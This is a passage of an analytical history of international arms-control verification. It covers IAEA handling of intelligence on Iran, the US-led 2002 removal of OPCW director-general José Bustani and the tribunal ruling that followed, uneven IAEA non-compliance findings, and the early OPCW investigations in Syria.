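According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), several member states had briefed the IAEA on possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s. For years the agency could not use these tips because inspectors needed Iran's permission to visit the suspected sites. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, said to come from an Iranian laptop, that described work on uranium conversion, high explosives, and fitting what looked like a nuclear warhead to a missile. The agency called this work the "alleged studies" and asked Iran to explain it.

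Iran could examine only part of the evidence. ElBaradei reported in May 2008 that the agency had seen some of the most important documents but had not been given copies, and that it held much of the rest only as electronic files it was not authorized to pass on. Iran called the documents forgeries and pointed out that the files lacked official markings. It also conceded that some of the names and organizations in them were real. It acknowledged having worked on fast-acting detonators but said they were for civilian and conventional military use. ElBaradei repeatedly asked the suppliers to let Iran see more.

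A fair hearing normally allows the accused to see the evidence, challenge where it came from and offer another explanation. Iran could offer explanations, but without the original documents it could not look for the kind of mistake that had exposed the Niger documents as forgeries. The suppliers had a serious reason to withhold the originals, since an original might identify the person who had copied it. Iran also withheld things that would have helped settle the matter, including interviews with the scientists named in the files.

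The agency tried to compensate by corroborating the intelligence. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten member states and judged it credible overall. The value of having so many suppliers depended on whether their sources were independent. If, for example, one report triples the odds that Iran did the work, three independent reports multiply the odds by 27, but three reports copied from the same stolen file only triple them. Iran could not check whether the sources were independent, and the agency could check only as far as the suppliers allowed.

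Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei in 2009, took what Hibbs calls "a calculated risk" by publishing the 2011 findings. Russia protested. Its diplomats had already begun calling the agency's methods "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador later adopted the phrase. In November 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's programme gave the Associated Press a graph of nuclear yield calculations, which Hibbs thinks the agency had probably already evaluated. The officials said they wanted to strengthen the case against Iran, which fitted the Russian and Iranian complaint well.

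Later evidence supports the central claim. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. In 2018 Israeli agents removed half a ton of files from a warehouse in Tehran. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, argues that the files document an effort to develop a nuclear weapon. These files also came from a rival of Iran, but the agency could compare them with its own inspections. The suppliers seem to have been substantially right about the alleged studies, though Iran had little chance to prove otherwise at the time.

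### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson explain in general terms when governments share such secrets. A state that knows of a violation may gain by exposing it, which they call an incrimination benefit. It may also lose, because others will change their behaviour once they learn what it can see (an adaptation cost). After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for instance, Serbian forces went back and destroyed the graves. A state faces a disclosure dilemma only when both the benefit and the cost are present. Removing the sensitive details is a poor solution because those details make the claim believable.

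An international organization can ease the dilemma with rules and secure storage that restrict who sees the information. The state can then share its intelligence with the organization, whose experts check the claim and publish their conclusions without the secret details. Carnegie and Carson predict that states will share more intelligence, especially about rivals, if it is better protected, and that violations will fall as a result.

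In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) tested the theory on nuclear weapons. They assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of proliferation. They found more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence. They also studied trade, investment and war crimes, and found that almost half of the international organizations in their data had some confidentiality process.

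Better protection more plausibly explains the increase in sharing than the fall in suspected facilities. The agency began accepting intelligence soon after the Cold War ended and the Iraqi programme came to light. It also adopted environmental sampling and gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s, and any of these changes could have discouraged cheating. The count of suspected facilities also omits well-hidden plants, and researchers can't observe the intelligence that governments chose not to share.

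Dair Alzour is a difficult case for the theory. Neither of the two governments that knew about the reactor told the IAEA, although both were rivals of Syria and the agency had long experience of protecting intelligence by 2007. Secure storage could not have solved their problem, because inspectors would have had to ask Syria for access, and the request would have revealed what Israel knew.

Carnegie and Carson accept that confidentiality gives informed states a subtle form of power, since they can start or stop supplying information. A review of their book, *Ethics & International Affairs*' *Briefly Noted* (2021), reports that the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state, and that this has led the agency to scrutinize Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. But Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency has no general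 right to search there for undeclared plants, even with American intelligence. Egypt and South Korea are better comparisons because both were American partners and parties to the treaty, and both had concealed some nuclear work from inspectors.

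## The removal of José Bustani, 2002

For nearly three years after the Security Council created UNMOVIC, Iraq refused to admit its inspectors. José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who led the OPCW, proposed that Iraq instead join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept OPCW inspectors. In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed him at the urging of the United States, with three years of his term left. American officials said he had mismanaged the organization, while Bustani said they wanted someone more obedient. A tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but his successor had already taken office.

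### From acclamation to dismissal

The Conference of all OPCW members appointed Bustani in May 1997. It renewed his appointment by acclamation on 19 May 2000, a year early, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, dated the renewal to April 2000, but Bustani's own papers also give May. His second term was to run until 12 May 2005, and the convention did not allow a third.

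Bustani circulated his correspondence to all members in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), where he wrote that the United States had itself proposed the early renewal. In February 2001, US Secretary of State Colin Powell called the organization's accomplishments "very impressive", and in May an American representative publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work".

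The campaign against Bustani began in late January 2002. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) cites an American official who said that the United States, working with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, had first approached Brazil. By Bustani's account, Brazil answered that it was satisfied with him and had no say in his future. On 18 February an American diplomat told two of his aides that he should leave within 30 days if he wanted to protect his reputation. Bustani wrote to Powell and offered to come to Washington. On 28 February the American representative to the OPCW asked him to resign, and he refused.

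In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation by the end of the month. The motion needed 28 votes but received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then gathered the support of a third of the member states, enough to convene the first special session of the Conference in the OPCW's history.

The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and Bustani told foreign ministers that it had threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left. Brugger's source, an OPCW official, described the threats as implicit. In *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, Bustani (2002) put the American contribution for that year at €12 million, half of it already paid. The remaining €6 million mattered because the OPCW was so short of cash that the State Department expected it to carry out only 55 percent of its planned inspections.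 After the vote, an American official indicated that Washington would speed up payment of what it owed.

Brazilian newspapers also alleged that the United States had paid other members' debts in return for their votes. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reported that a State Department official flatly denied this, and no evidence for it has emerged.

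On 22 April the Conference voted to dismiss Bustani with immediate effect. The roll call in the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists 48 states in favour, 7 against and 43 abstaining. Most European governments voted for dismissal, as did Japan and India. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, and France abstained.

### How the abstentions worked

The Council needed two-thirds of all its members, but the Conference needed only two-thirds of those present and voting, which left abstentions out of the count. Each body's rule would have reversed the other's result:

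| | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed if all members count | Votes needed if only votes cast count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 of 41 | 15 of 22 |
| Conference, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 97 of 145 | 37 of 55 |

The 48 states that voted to remove Bustani cast 87 percent of the votes but made up only 33 percent of the membership. The motion needed a two-thirds majority, so at least 25 votes against it would have blocked it. Seven states voted against it and 43 abstained. If 18 of the abstaining states had voted against the motion, Bustani would have kept his job.

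Bustani had warned governments in his letter of 2 April that an abstention would help the motion and that anyone who wanted him to stay had to vote against it. Governments that abstained therefore had good reason to know they were helping to remove him. Abstaining let them avoid offending Washington without voting for the dismissal.

Thirteen of the 113 states that attended do not appear in the roll call. Some had probably lost their votes because of unpaid dues, and others had not yet presented formal credentials. They could have changed the outcome only if most of them and several abstaining states had voted against the motion.

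The British government explained its vote by saying that Bustani had clearly lost the confidence of "a significant number" of Council members, and that the OPCW needed a head whom everyone could trust (Hansard, 2002). It thus used the failed Council motion, which only 17 of 41 members had supported, as a reason for dismissal. A state could use the same reasoning against any director-general by organizing a large enough minority.

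### Mismanagement or Iraq

Mahley (2002), head of the US delegation, presented the American case in a speech included in *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. He accused Bustani of deficit spending in 2000, poor financial management afterwards, arbitrary personnel decisions and disdain for the Council. He said the Council had struggled to get accurate figures during the financial crisis of 2001. He conceded that Bustani was not solely responsible for the crisis, and he declined to detail particular failings. An earlier American paper had listed about thirty complaints.

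Bustani answered the financial charges. Countries with chemical weapons had to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting the destruction of their stocks, and the budget counted those payments as income. In 2000 one country failed to destroy weapons on schedule, so the inspections did not take place and the OPCW did not receive the income. In 2001 the OPCW could spend only €56 million of the €59.6 million due to it, because some members paid late. Under its rules, it had to return the difference to the members. Bustani added that auditors had found no mismanagement and that every head of finance and administration since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington.

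An organization with clean accounts can still be badly run. Trevor Findlay, who directed VERTIC, a London research group on verification, called the American effort to remove Bustani "ham fisted" and partly blamed unpaid American dues for the OPCW's troubles. But he also thought the OPCW's management and transparency needed much improvement. Because he criticized both sides, the complaints about how the organization was run are harder to dismiss as invented.

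In its paper, the United States accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five states that had protested to him about finances and verification. He replied that an inspection plan needed four signatures and that he could not choose sites himself. But he acknowledged deciding in March 2001 to carry out all 25 industry inspections planned for the year in the two months before the annual Conference, saying he wanted to get the work done. The governments concerned may have seen this as an attempt to pressure them just before a budget debate. The published documents do not show who was right.

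Mahley also read out an offer that the United States had received privately on 5 April. According to the offer, Bustani would be prepared to give the post of deputy director-general to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if Washington dropped the special session. The text refers to Bustani in the third person, and Mahley did not say who had delivered it. If it came from Bustani, he was willing to trade a senior appointment to keep his own job while telling other governments that he gave no member special treatment. The American would have replaced John Gee, an Australian. An American official told Brugger that an earlier attempt by Bustani to remove Gee had been the last straw.

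Bustani, however, offered to let any independent body investigate him, and the United States refused. The refusal counts against Washington, which was asking other governments to act on allegations that an inquiry could have tested. After the vote, the Conference's chairman said that under Bustani the OPCW had become "one of the foremost multilateral disarmament Organisations" (OPCW, 2002). Some of this praise was courtesy, but it fits poorly with the American charge of gross negligence.

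Bustani said he was targeted because he had treated all members equally, including the largest contributors, and had tried to bring Iraq into the convention. He had suggested that the Security Council could use Iraqi membership to break the deadlock over inspections. An unnamed State Department official ridiculed the idea that this was the reason for the campaign. But the American paper itself included complaints about Iraq, namely that Bustani had offered inspectors over members' objections and had tried to impose the convention's limits on a matter that belonged to the Security Council.

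That complaint had a reasonable basis. The Security Council had given UNMOVIC wider powers in Iraq than the convention gave the OPCW, and Iraq might have used the milder inspections as an excuse to keep refusing the stricter ones. Iraq would also have been harder to attack if it had joined the convention and admitted inspectors. Officials who wanted stronger inspections and those who wanted a war could both have objected to Bustani's plan.

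John Bolton, an under secretary of state, ran the campaign to remove Bustani. Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who had worked under him, told the Associated Press in 2005 that the idea had not come from Bolton, but that he had taken it up enthusiastically and had decided Bustani had to go because of the Iraq initiative. In 2013 Bolton told the New York Times that he had personally advised Bustani to resign and had offered him a dignified exit. He maintained that Bustani was removed for incompetence. In 2018 Bustani told The Intercept that Bolton had given him 24 hours to leave and had mentioned his children in a threatening way. Bustani's papers from 2002 refer to threats only in general terms.

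Bohlen's account deserves the most weight, because she had worked for the side that won and had no position of her own to defend. But she spoke while the Senate was considering Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations, which gave his critics a reason to speak up. Bustani and Bolton both had more at stake in their own accounts, and Bustani later joined the critics of the OPCW's investigation at Douma in Syria.

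Both explanations are probably partly true. Disputes over money and management, which went back at least to 2001, help explain why so many governments were willing to see Bustani go, but Iraq better explains why the United States could not wait for an inquiry. Neither side cited a technical finding which Bustani had altered or which the United States had tried to alter.

### What the tribunal decided

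The convention sets out how members appoint a director-general but has no provision for dismissing one. In March 2002 the OPCW's legal adviser concluded that members could not dismiss a director-general during a term. Bustani circulated that opinion the day before the vote, in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). In July he complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal published its judgment on 16 July 2003.

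The OPCW first argued that the ILO Administrative Tribunal had no jurisdiction because a director-general was not a member of staff, which the organisation's rules defined as people under his authority. The tribunal rejected this, citing the convention's phrase "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". The OPCW also argued that the dismissal was a political decision by its highest organ. The judges held that ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons for it are political. They also excused Bustani from using the OPCW's internal appeals procedure first, since he would have had to appeal to a panel created under his own authority and get the final decision from his successor.

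On the substance, the Tribunal accepted that the special session was properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers, but it objected to the reason given for the dismissal. The Conference's decision cited only a "lack of confidence" that put the organization in jeopardy. The judges assumed that the majority agreed with Washington's criticisms, but the decision contained no charge that Bustani could answer and no finding against him.

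The Tribunal then reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an international organization's head because governments cannot threaten to end it whenever he displeases them. If the members could dismiss him at their "unfettered discretion", he would always be open to pressure. The judges allowed that members might exceptionally dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been able to do.

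The Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary and most allowances up to 12 May 2005, minus what it had paid him when he left, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme of technical assistance for developing countries.

Bustani did not return to office because he had not asked to. The Conference had appointed his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint. Reinstating Bustani would have left the OPCW with two lawful heads or forced it to remove Pfirter.

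The remedy was cheap for the governments that had wanted him out. Pfirter's net base salary, according to the OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), was $142,813 a year for an official with dependants. If Bustani's was similar, his lost salary for three years and three weeks would have been about $437,000 before allowances. The OPCW paid, so all its members shared the cost, including Brazil and the others that had voted to keep him, and the United States owed only its usual share.

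### May a staff tribunal overrule governments?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the judges should have taken the case. In 1973, the Tribunal had refused to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's plenipotentiary conference, the union's legislative body. The Tribunal said in 2003 that the earlier ruling did not apply, because Bustani was challenging a decision about one person's job.

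Klabbers (2004), in *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, questioned the Tribunal's approach. He thought that the Tribunal had placed legal limits on a highly political act by treating it as an ordinary employment matter, without admitting what it was doing. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, makes the related point that a director-general is both an employee and the holder of an office under the organization's constitution, and that the judges mostly considered the first role. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO*, an article in a Brazilian journal, welcomes the decision for strengthening the autonomy of international organizations.

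One view is that the Conference was making a political decision about who should lead the organization, much like a parliament's vote of confidence in a prime minister, and that three judges are poorly placed to second-guess 48 governments. On this view, the judgment forces members to keep an incompetent director-general for up to four years unless he commits grave misconduct. The opposing argument is that a prime minister is supposed to depend on parliament's support, whereas the convention forbids members to influence a director-general in his duties. A director-general whom members can remove at will has to consider how each inspection will affect their support.

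The second argument suits a verification body better, because its head may have to report that a powerful member has broken the rules. The judgment also left governments with more freedom than its critics feared. They kept the director-general they had chosen and paid compensation to the one they had dismissed. They still lacked a fair procedure for removing a bad director-general. Pfirter's terms of appointment let him resign on six months' notice but contained no procedure for dismissing him.

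### Choosing a head instead of removing one

Klabbers notes that earlier clashes between states and the heads of international organizations usually died down or ended with the official failing to win another term. His example is Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the United States kept from a second term as UN secretary-general in 1996. Bustani's case was unusual because he had already begun his second and last term, so members who disliked him had to wait until 2005 or dismiss him.

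The Bush administration tried a quieter method than dismissal against Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, who had told the Security Council that the Niger documents were forgeries. His second term ended in 2005, and the administration opposed a third, citing a policy of the largest contributors that heads of international organizations should serve no more than two terms. The IAEA had not followed this rule before, since Sigvard Eklund had served five terms and Hans Blix four. American officials also thought ElBaradei was too lenient towards Iran.

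In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him. The officials it quoted said the calls showed no wrongdoing. The United States also looked for a rival candidate and approached Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, who declined. No challenger had entered the race when nominations closed at the end of the month.

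The United States needed only 12 of the 35 governors to block ElBaradei's third term, because the appointment required a two-thirds majority, but it couldn't find enough support. ElBaradei met the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, in June 2005, and a few days later the United States joined a consensus on the Board to reappoint him. The failed attempt didn't cause the IAEA anything like the crisis at the OPCW.

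The 2009 contest to succeed him was close. Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom the United States and most Western governments supported, faced Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, who had wide support among developing countries. In the deciding vote in July, 23 governors supported Amano, 11 opposed him and one abstained. The abstention was excluded from the total, as abstentions had been at the OPCW in 2002, so Amano had just over the two-thirds majority he needed. If the abstaining governor had voted against him, he would have fallen just short.

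In October 2009, before Amano took office, the American mission in Vienna sent Washington a cable about a conversation with him. The Guardian published the cable, obtained by WikiLeaks, in 2010. According to the cable, Amano said he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He also said he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be independent.

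The cable is an American diplomat's summary of what Amano said, and an incoming director-general has reasons to flatter an important supporter. It records the assurance he gave but not how he handled the evidence. His best-known decision on Iran was to publish the findings of November 2011. Later evidence supported their central claim. The cable damaged the agency's reputation because Iran could now quote the Americans' own words when it called Amano partisan.

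Blocking a candidate is usually a quieter way to steer a verification body than removing its head. The government does not have to accuse anyone of incompetence, give reasons or withstand a judge's scrutiny, and a candidate who was never appointed has no contract to defend. At the OPCW, 14 of the Council's 41 members can withhold the recommendation that a candidate needs. Under the OPCW's *Road Map for the Process of the Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), the Council still recommends a candidate, the Conference still appoints one, and a director-general can still serve at most two terms. After the first four-year term, a reappointed director-general therefore no longer needs to seek members' support for another. The IAEA has no such limit, so reappointment is always a possible reward.

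Choosing an agency's head is also a less reliable means of control than dismissing him. The United States had supported Bustani twice and had backed ElBaradei in 1997. Neither behaved as Washington later wished, because each had a fixed term and his own staff, and answered to many other governments.

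## Uneven findings of non-compliance at the IAEA, 2003 to 2011

In 2004, while the United States was looking for someone to replace ElBaradei, the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt. The Board expressed concern but took no further action. Between 2004 and 2011, it found Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance and reported them to the Security Council. South Korea is an American ally and Egypt receives large amounts of American aid, whereas the United States had long treated the other three as adversaries. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt (2009) warned that Iran was exploiting the inconsistency. He had headed the agency's safeguards department until 2005, so he was partly judging reports by his own staff.

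### A term without a definition

Article XII.C of the Statute uses the word "shall" for every step in referring a case to the Security Council. Inspectors must report non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and must report it to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all IAEA members.

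The IAEA's Statute doesn't define non-compliance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't use the word. The agency's glossary defines it as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", which Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, considers circular. Read literally, Article XII.C of the Statute covers the breach of any condition in a safeguards agreement. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office at the time, objects in *Defining Noncompliance* (2009) that this reading would fill the Security Council's agenda with minor cases. He would limit the term to breaches with actual or potential significance for the spread of nuclear weapons.

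The safeguards agreements that treaty members sign make the matter less clear. Under paragraph 19 of the standard text, the Board "may" report a state when inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board therefore doesn't have to prove that a state is building a bomb. Findlay takes "may" as a sign of flexibility. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) concluded from the negotiating history that the drafters wanted to let the Board act on strong suspicion, and did not mean to let it keep quiet about non-compliance it had already found.

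If Carlson is right, the Board can choose whether to find a state non-compliant but must report any such finding to the Security Council. A government that wants to keep a friendly state from being reported would then have to stop the Board from making the finding.

### Five cases

The table draws on Findlay and Goldschmidt. Each delay runs from the first disclosure, public allegation or approach by the agency.

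| | Undeclared activity | Secretariat's wording | Board's action | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Over a decade of work towards uranium enrichment; weapon design documents | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Non-compliance, March 2004; reported "for information purposes only" | Findlay gives no count | Under 3 months |
| South Korea | Laser enrichment of about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000; earlier conversion and plutonium experiments | "a matter of serious concern" | No finding, November 2004; summary by the chair | No resolution | About 3 months |
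| Egypt | Unreported uranium and thorium, irradiation experiments and laboratories | "a matter of concern" | No finding, 2005; summary by the chair | No resolution | About 5 months to the secretariat's report |
| Iran | Enrichment, conversion and plutonium experiments over many years | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | Non-compliance, September 2005; reported February 2006 | 22, 1, 12; then 27, 3, 5 | 37 months; nearly 42 to the report |
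| Syria | A reactor under construction, bombed in 2007 | "very likely a nuclear reactor" | Non-compliance and report, June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | 37 months |

The secretariat did not use the term "non-compliance" in any of these five cases. In the agency's three earlier cases (Iraq, Romania and North Korea), governors had broadly agreed about what had happened, so nobody argued over the word. It became contentious in Iran's case because the United States wanted an explicit finding that would oblige the Board to report the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei asked his lawyers, who told him that he could choose his words and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. He later said that he had avoided the term so as not to prejudice the Board.

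Olli Heinonen, who succeeded Goldschmidt as head of safeguards, told Findlay that certain member states had pressed the secretariat to leave the word "non-compliance" out of its Iran report, a change that would have helped Iran. The secretariat's November 2003 report still said that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities, but added that there was "no evidence" so far of a link to a weapons programme. American officials were furious about that sentence, which Findlay calls technically true but unnecessary.

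Australia complained that the secretariat had let politics into a technical judgement by avoiding the word "non-compliance". Findlay disagrees, because he thinks governments should take responsibility for the verdict. His argument is strongest if the secretariat describes similar conduct in similar terms, which it didn't quite do here. It said that Libya and Iran had breached their obligations, but that South Korea and Egypt had failed to report activities "in accordance with" theirs. Failing to make a required report also breaches a state's agreement, so the secretariat used milder language for the same kind of legal fault. The Board then found Libya and Iran in non-compliance, but not South Korea or Egypt. The secretariat may have been anticipating the Board's wishes, or both may have been responding to more serious conduct by Libya and Iran.

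### The votes on Iran

The United States wanted the Board to act in June 2003, ten months after an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. France, Germany and Britain chose to negotiate. In October Iran promised them that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and the three governments indicated that the Board could then settle the matter without the Security Council. A second agreement in November 2004 again postponed a finding of non-compliance.

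Carlson writes that Iran was clearly in non-compliance by 2003, but that the Board waited because a finding might have led Iran to end cooperation or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Political considerations therefore protected Iran for two years from a finding that the evidence already supported, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that the Board punishes Washington's enemies.

In August 2005 Iran's new government resumed uranium conversion. The three European governments proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council but dropped this from their proposal when China and Russia objected. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions. The resolution also stated that Iran's activities raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council. As the Arms Control Association notes, this linked the finding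 to Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which requires the agency to notify the Council of such questions. The draft of a later finding on Iran, quoted by PBS, used the same phrase. The Board postponed the report to the Council, which it could do because the Statute sets no deadline.

Iran began removing IAEA seals at Natanz in January 2006. On 4 February the Board, whose elected membership had partly changed, voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with five abstentions. Cuba, Venezuela and Syria voted against. Iran said the decision had no legal basis because the inspectors had never reported "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that the inspectors had not used the word about Libya either, and the Board had still reported Libya. His answer is sound, but Iran could not have raised this objection if the secretariat had used the Statute's own term.

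### India's votes

India voted for both resolutions. In July 2005 President Bush had offered it civilian nuclear trade, although India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the offer required Congress to change American law. Shortly before the 2006 vote David Mulford, the American ambassador in New Delhi, said publicly that the effect on Congress would be "devastating" if India did not vote against Iran. The Indian government rejected any link and said it would decide on the merits. In 2007 The Hindu reported that Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had told an audience in New Delhi that the votes were "coerced".

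In 2005, India's delegation said that a finding of non-compliance against Iran was not justified, but it voted for a resolution that made one. It explained that the resolution kept the dispute at the IAEA for the time being. India also had its own reasons to worry about Iran, which had bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. India voted against Iran again in November 2009, a year after the U.S. Congress had approved the nuclear agreement with India.

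Still, there is strong evidence that the agreement influenced India's first two votes. The resolutions would have passed without India, by 21 to 1 and 26 to 3, but its votes gave Washington the support of a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members had often defended Iran.

### The vote on Syria

Western governments were slow to press the case against Syria, although it was an adversary that had almost certainly built a reactor in secret. ElBaradei suspected that they hoped to draw Syria away from Iran. According to a leaked American cable cited by Findlay, a British adviser told Amano in 2010 that he could not "slay too many dragons at once".

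On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Findlay calls this the most divisive vote on non-compliance in the agency's history. The resolution could pass with fewer than half of the Board's 35 members in favor because abstentions did not count. Fourteen of the 17 were the United States and its treaty allies, including South Korea, which had co-sponsored the resolution. China, Russia, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against, and India abstained.

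The governors divided along political lines, but that does not make the finding wrong. Russia conceded that Syria might have done something wrong but argued against going to the Security Council on the grounds that a destroyed building no longer threatened peace. That argument did not dispute the technical finding. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian inspector in the secretariat, did dispute that the building had been a reactor. He worked in a different section from the one handling Syria, and according to Findlay's sources the department heard him fully before overruling him. Syria could have strengthened his case by letting inspectors examine the rubble.

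Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, made a more practical criticism. He wanted the agency to demand a special inspection first, because a refusal would have given the Board firmer grounds than an assessment of what was "very likely".

### Bias or judgement?

Goldschmidt calls the decisions on South Korea and Egypt "unfortunate precedents". South Korea had turned away inspectors who asked to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and imported fuel rods enriched to 10 percent, and some of its undeclared experiments continued until 2003. The Board did not treat Iran's breaches as trivial, although Iran had used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges at one workshop.

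Findlay thinks politics played a dominant role in the South Korean decision. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. Findlay adds that South Korea lobbied hard in Washington and that some State Department officials did not want a key ally treated like Iran, though John Bolton suggested reporting South Korea. In the end the American ambassador told the Board that the case was not worth sending to the Security Council, although his government had been demanding that Iran's case be sent there.

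Carlson replies that the Statute requires the Board to use its judgement, and that judgement need not be political. He compared the seven cases up to 2009 on five factors. He marked both possible weapons-related elements and an intention to scale up production as absent only in South Korea and Egypt, the two states the Board did not find non-compliant. Undeclared production of fissile material, the material that can fuel a bomb, did not distinguish the cases, because he marked all seven states as having done it (Egypt on a very small scale). Obstruction did not either, since the Board found against Libya and Romania even though they had cooperated.

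These two factors explain more than Goldschmidt's kilogram figures. Iran's small centrifuge tests mattered because Iran was building an enrichment plant that could use the results, and Egypt had no such plant. But Carlson compiled his comparison after the Board had decided, and he is generous to South Korea in recording no obstruction, which is accurate only for the period after it admitted the experiments.

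Later evidence supports leniency towards South Korea more than towards Egypt. By 2007 the agency had been able to conclude that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use, because the country had cooperated under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Egypt had no such agreement. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there in 2007 and 2008, and Heinonen wrote in 2010 that the agency had still not determined where they came from.

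The Board also had the milder option of finding a state in non-compliance and informing the Security Council without asking for action. It did this with Libya, whose cooperation it praised, eight months before it considered South Korea. It had done much the same in 1992 with Romania, whose overthrown dictatorship had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Carlson's defence explains why South Korea and Egypt did not deserve to be treated like Iran, but not why they were treated more leniently than Romania. Goldschmidt has the better argument on that point, and the lobbying that Findlay describes is a plausible reason for the leniency.

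Goldschmidt proposed that the Board correct both decisions by resolution and in future treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the secretariat said otherwise. Carlson called this rule too rigid and preferred guidelines. Findlay doubts that definitions or guidelines would settle the marginal cases. Goldschmidt's rule would make it harder for the Board to avoid a finding by saying nothing, but it would also give governments more reason to lobby the secretariat to exempt friendly states.

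### Why statistics can't settle it

By 2015 the secretariat had reported only eight states to the Board for violating safeguards, too few for a useful statistical test. If the Board had spared two of the eight at random, the chance of it choosing the two American partners, South Korea and Egypt, would have been 1 in 28 (the number of possible pairs), or about 4 percent. This low probability supports bias and Carlson's explanation equally well, because these were also the only two states without signs of a weapons-related programme. To separate the explanations, researchers would need different cases, such as an American ally caught with a large secret enrichment plant.

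Economists have had more data on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also depends heavily on its largest member, the United States. In *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (2008), Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland examined forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower, and therefore more flattering, inflation forecasts. So did countries that owed the IMF more relative to the size of their economies.

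The study is only an analogy for the IAEA. Governments that vote with Washington may differ from others in ways that also affect forecasting errors. The bias appeared in the work of IMF staff, whereas the dispute at the IAEA is mainly about votes by governments. The economists could also compare each forecast with actual inflation, but nobody has a similar independent measure of how serious a safeguards breach was.

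## How the OPCW gained the power to attribute attacks in Syria, 2013 to 2018

A laboratory can find sarin in a soil sample without learning which side in a civil war released it. Until 2018, the OPCW's own investigators in Syria were allowed to say that a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations named attackers from 2016 until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. In 2018, the OPCW's members voted to give that task to the organisation's secretariat.

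### Establishing the attack without naming the attacker

A United Nations team was in Damascus on 21 August 2013, investigating earlier allegations, when rockets carrying sarin hit the nearby Ghouta area. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob 2019) gives estimates ranging from just over 300 casualties to about 1,500. The team examined seven alleged attacks and found that chemical weapons had certainly or very probably been used in four, including Ghouta. It had no mandate to determine who was responsible. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, while Syria and Russia blamed the armed opposition.

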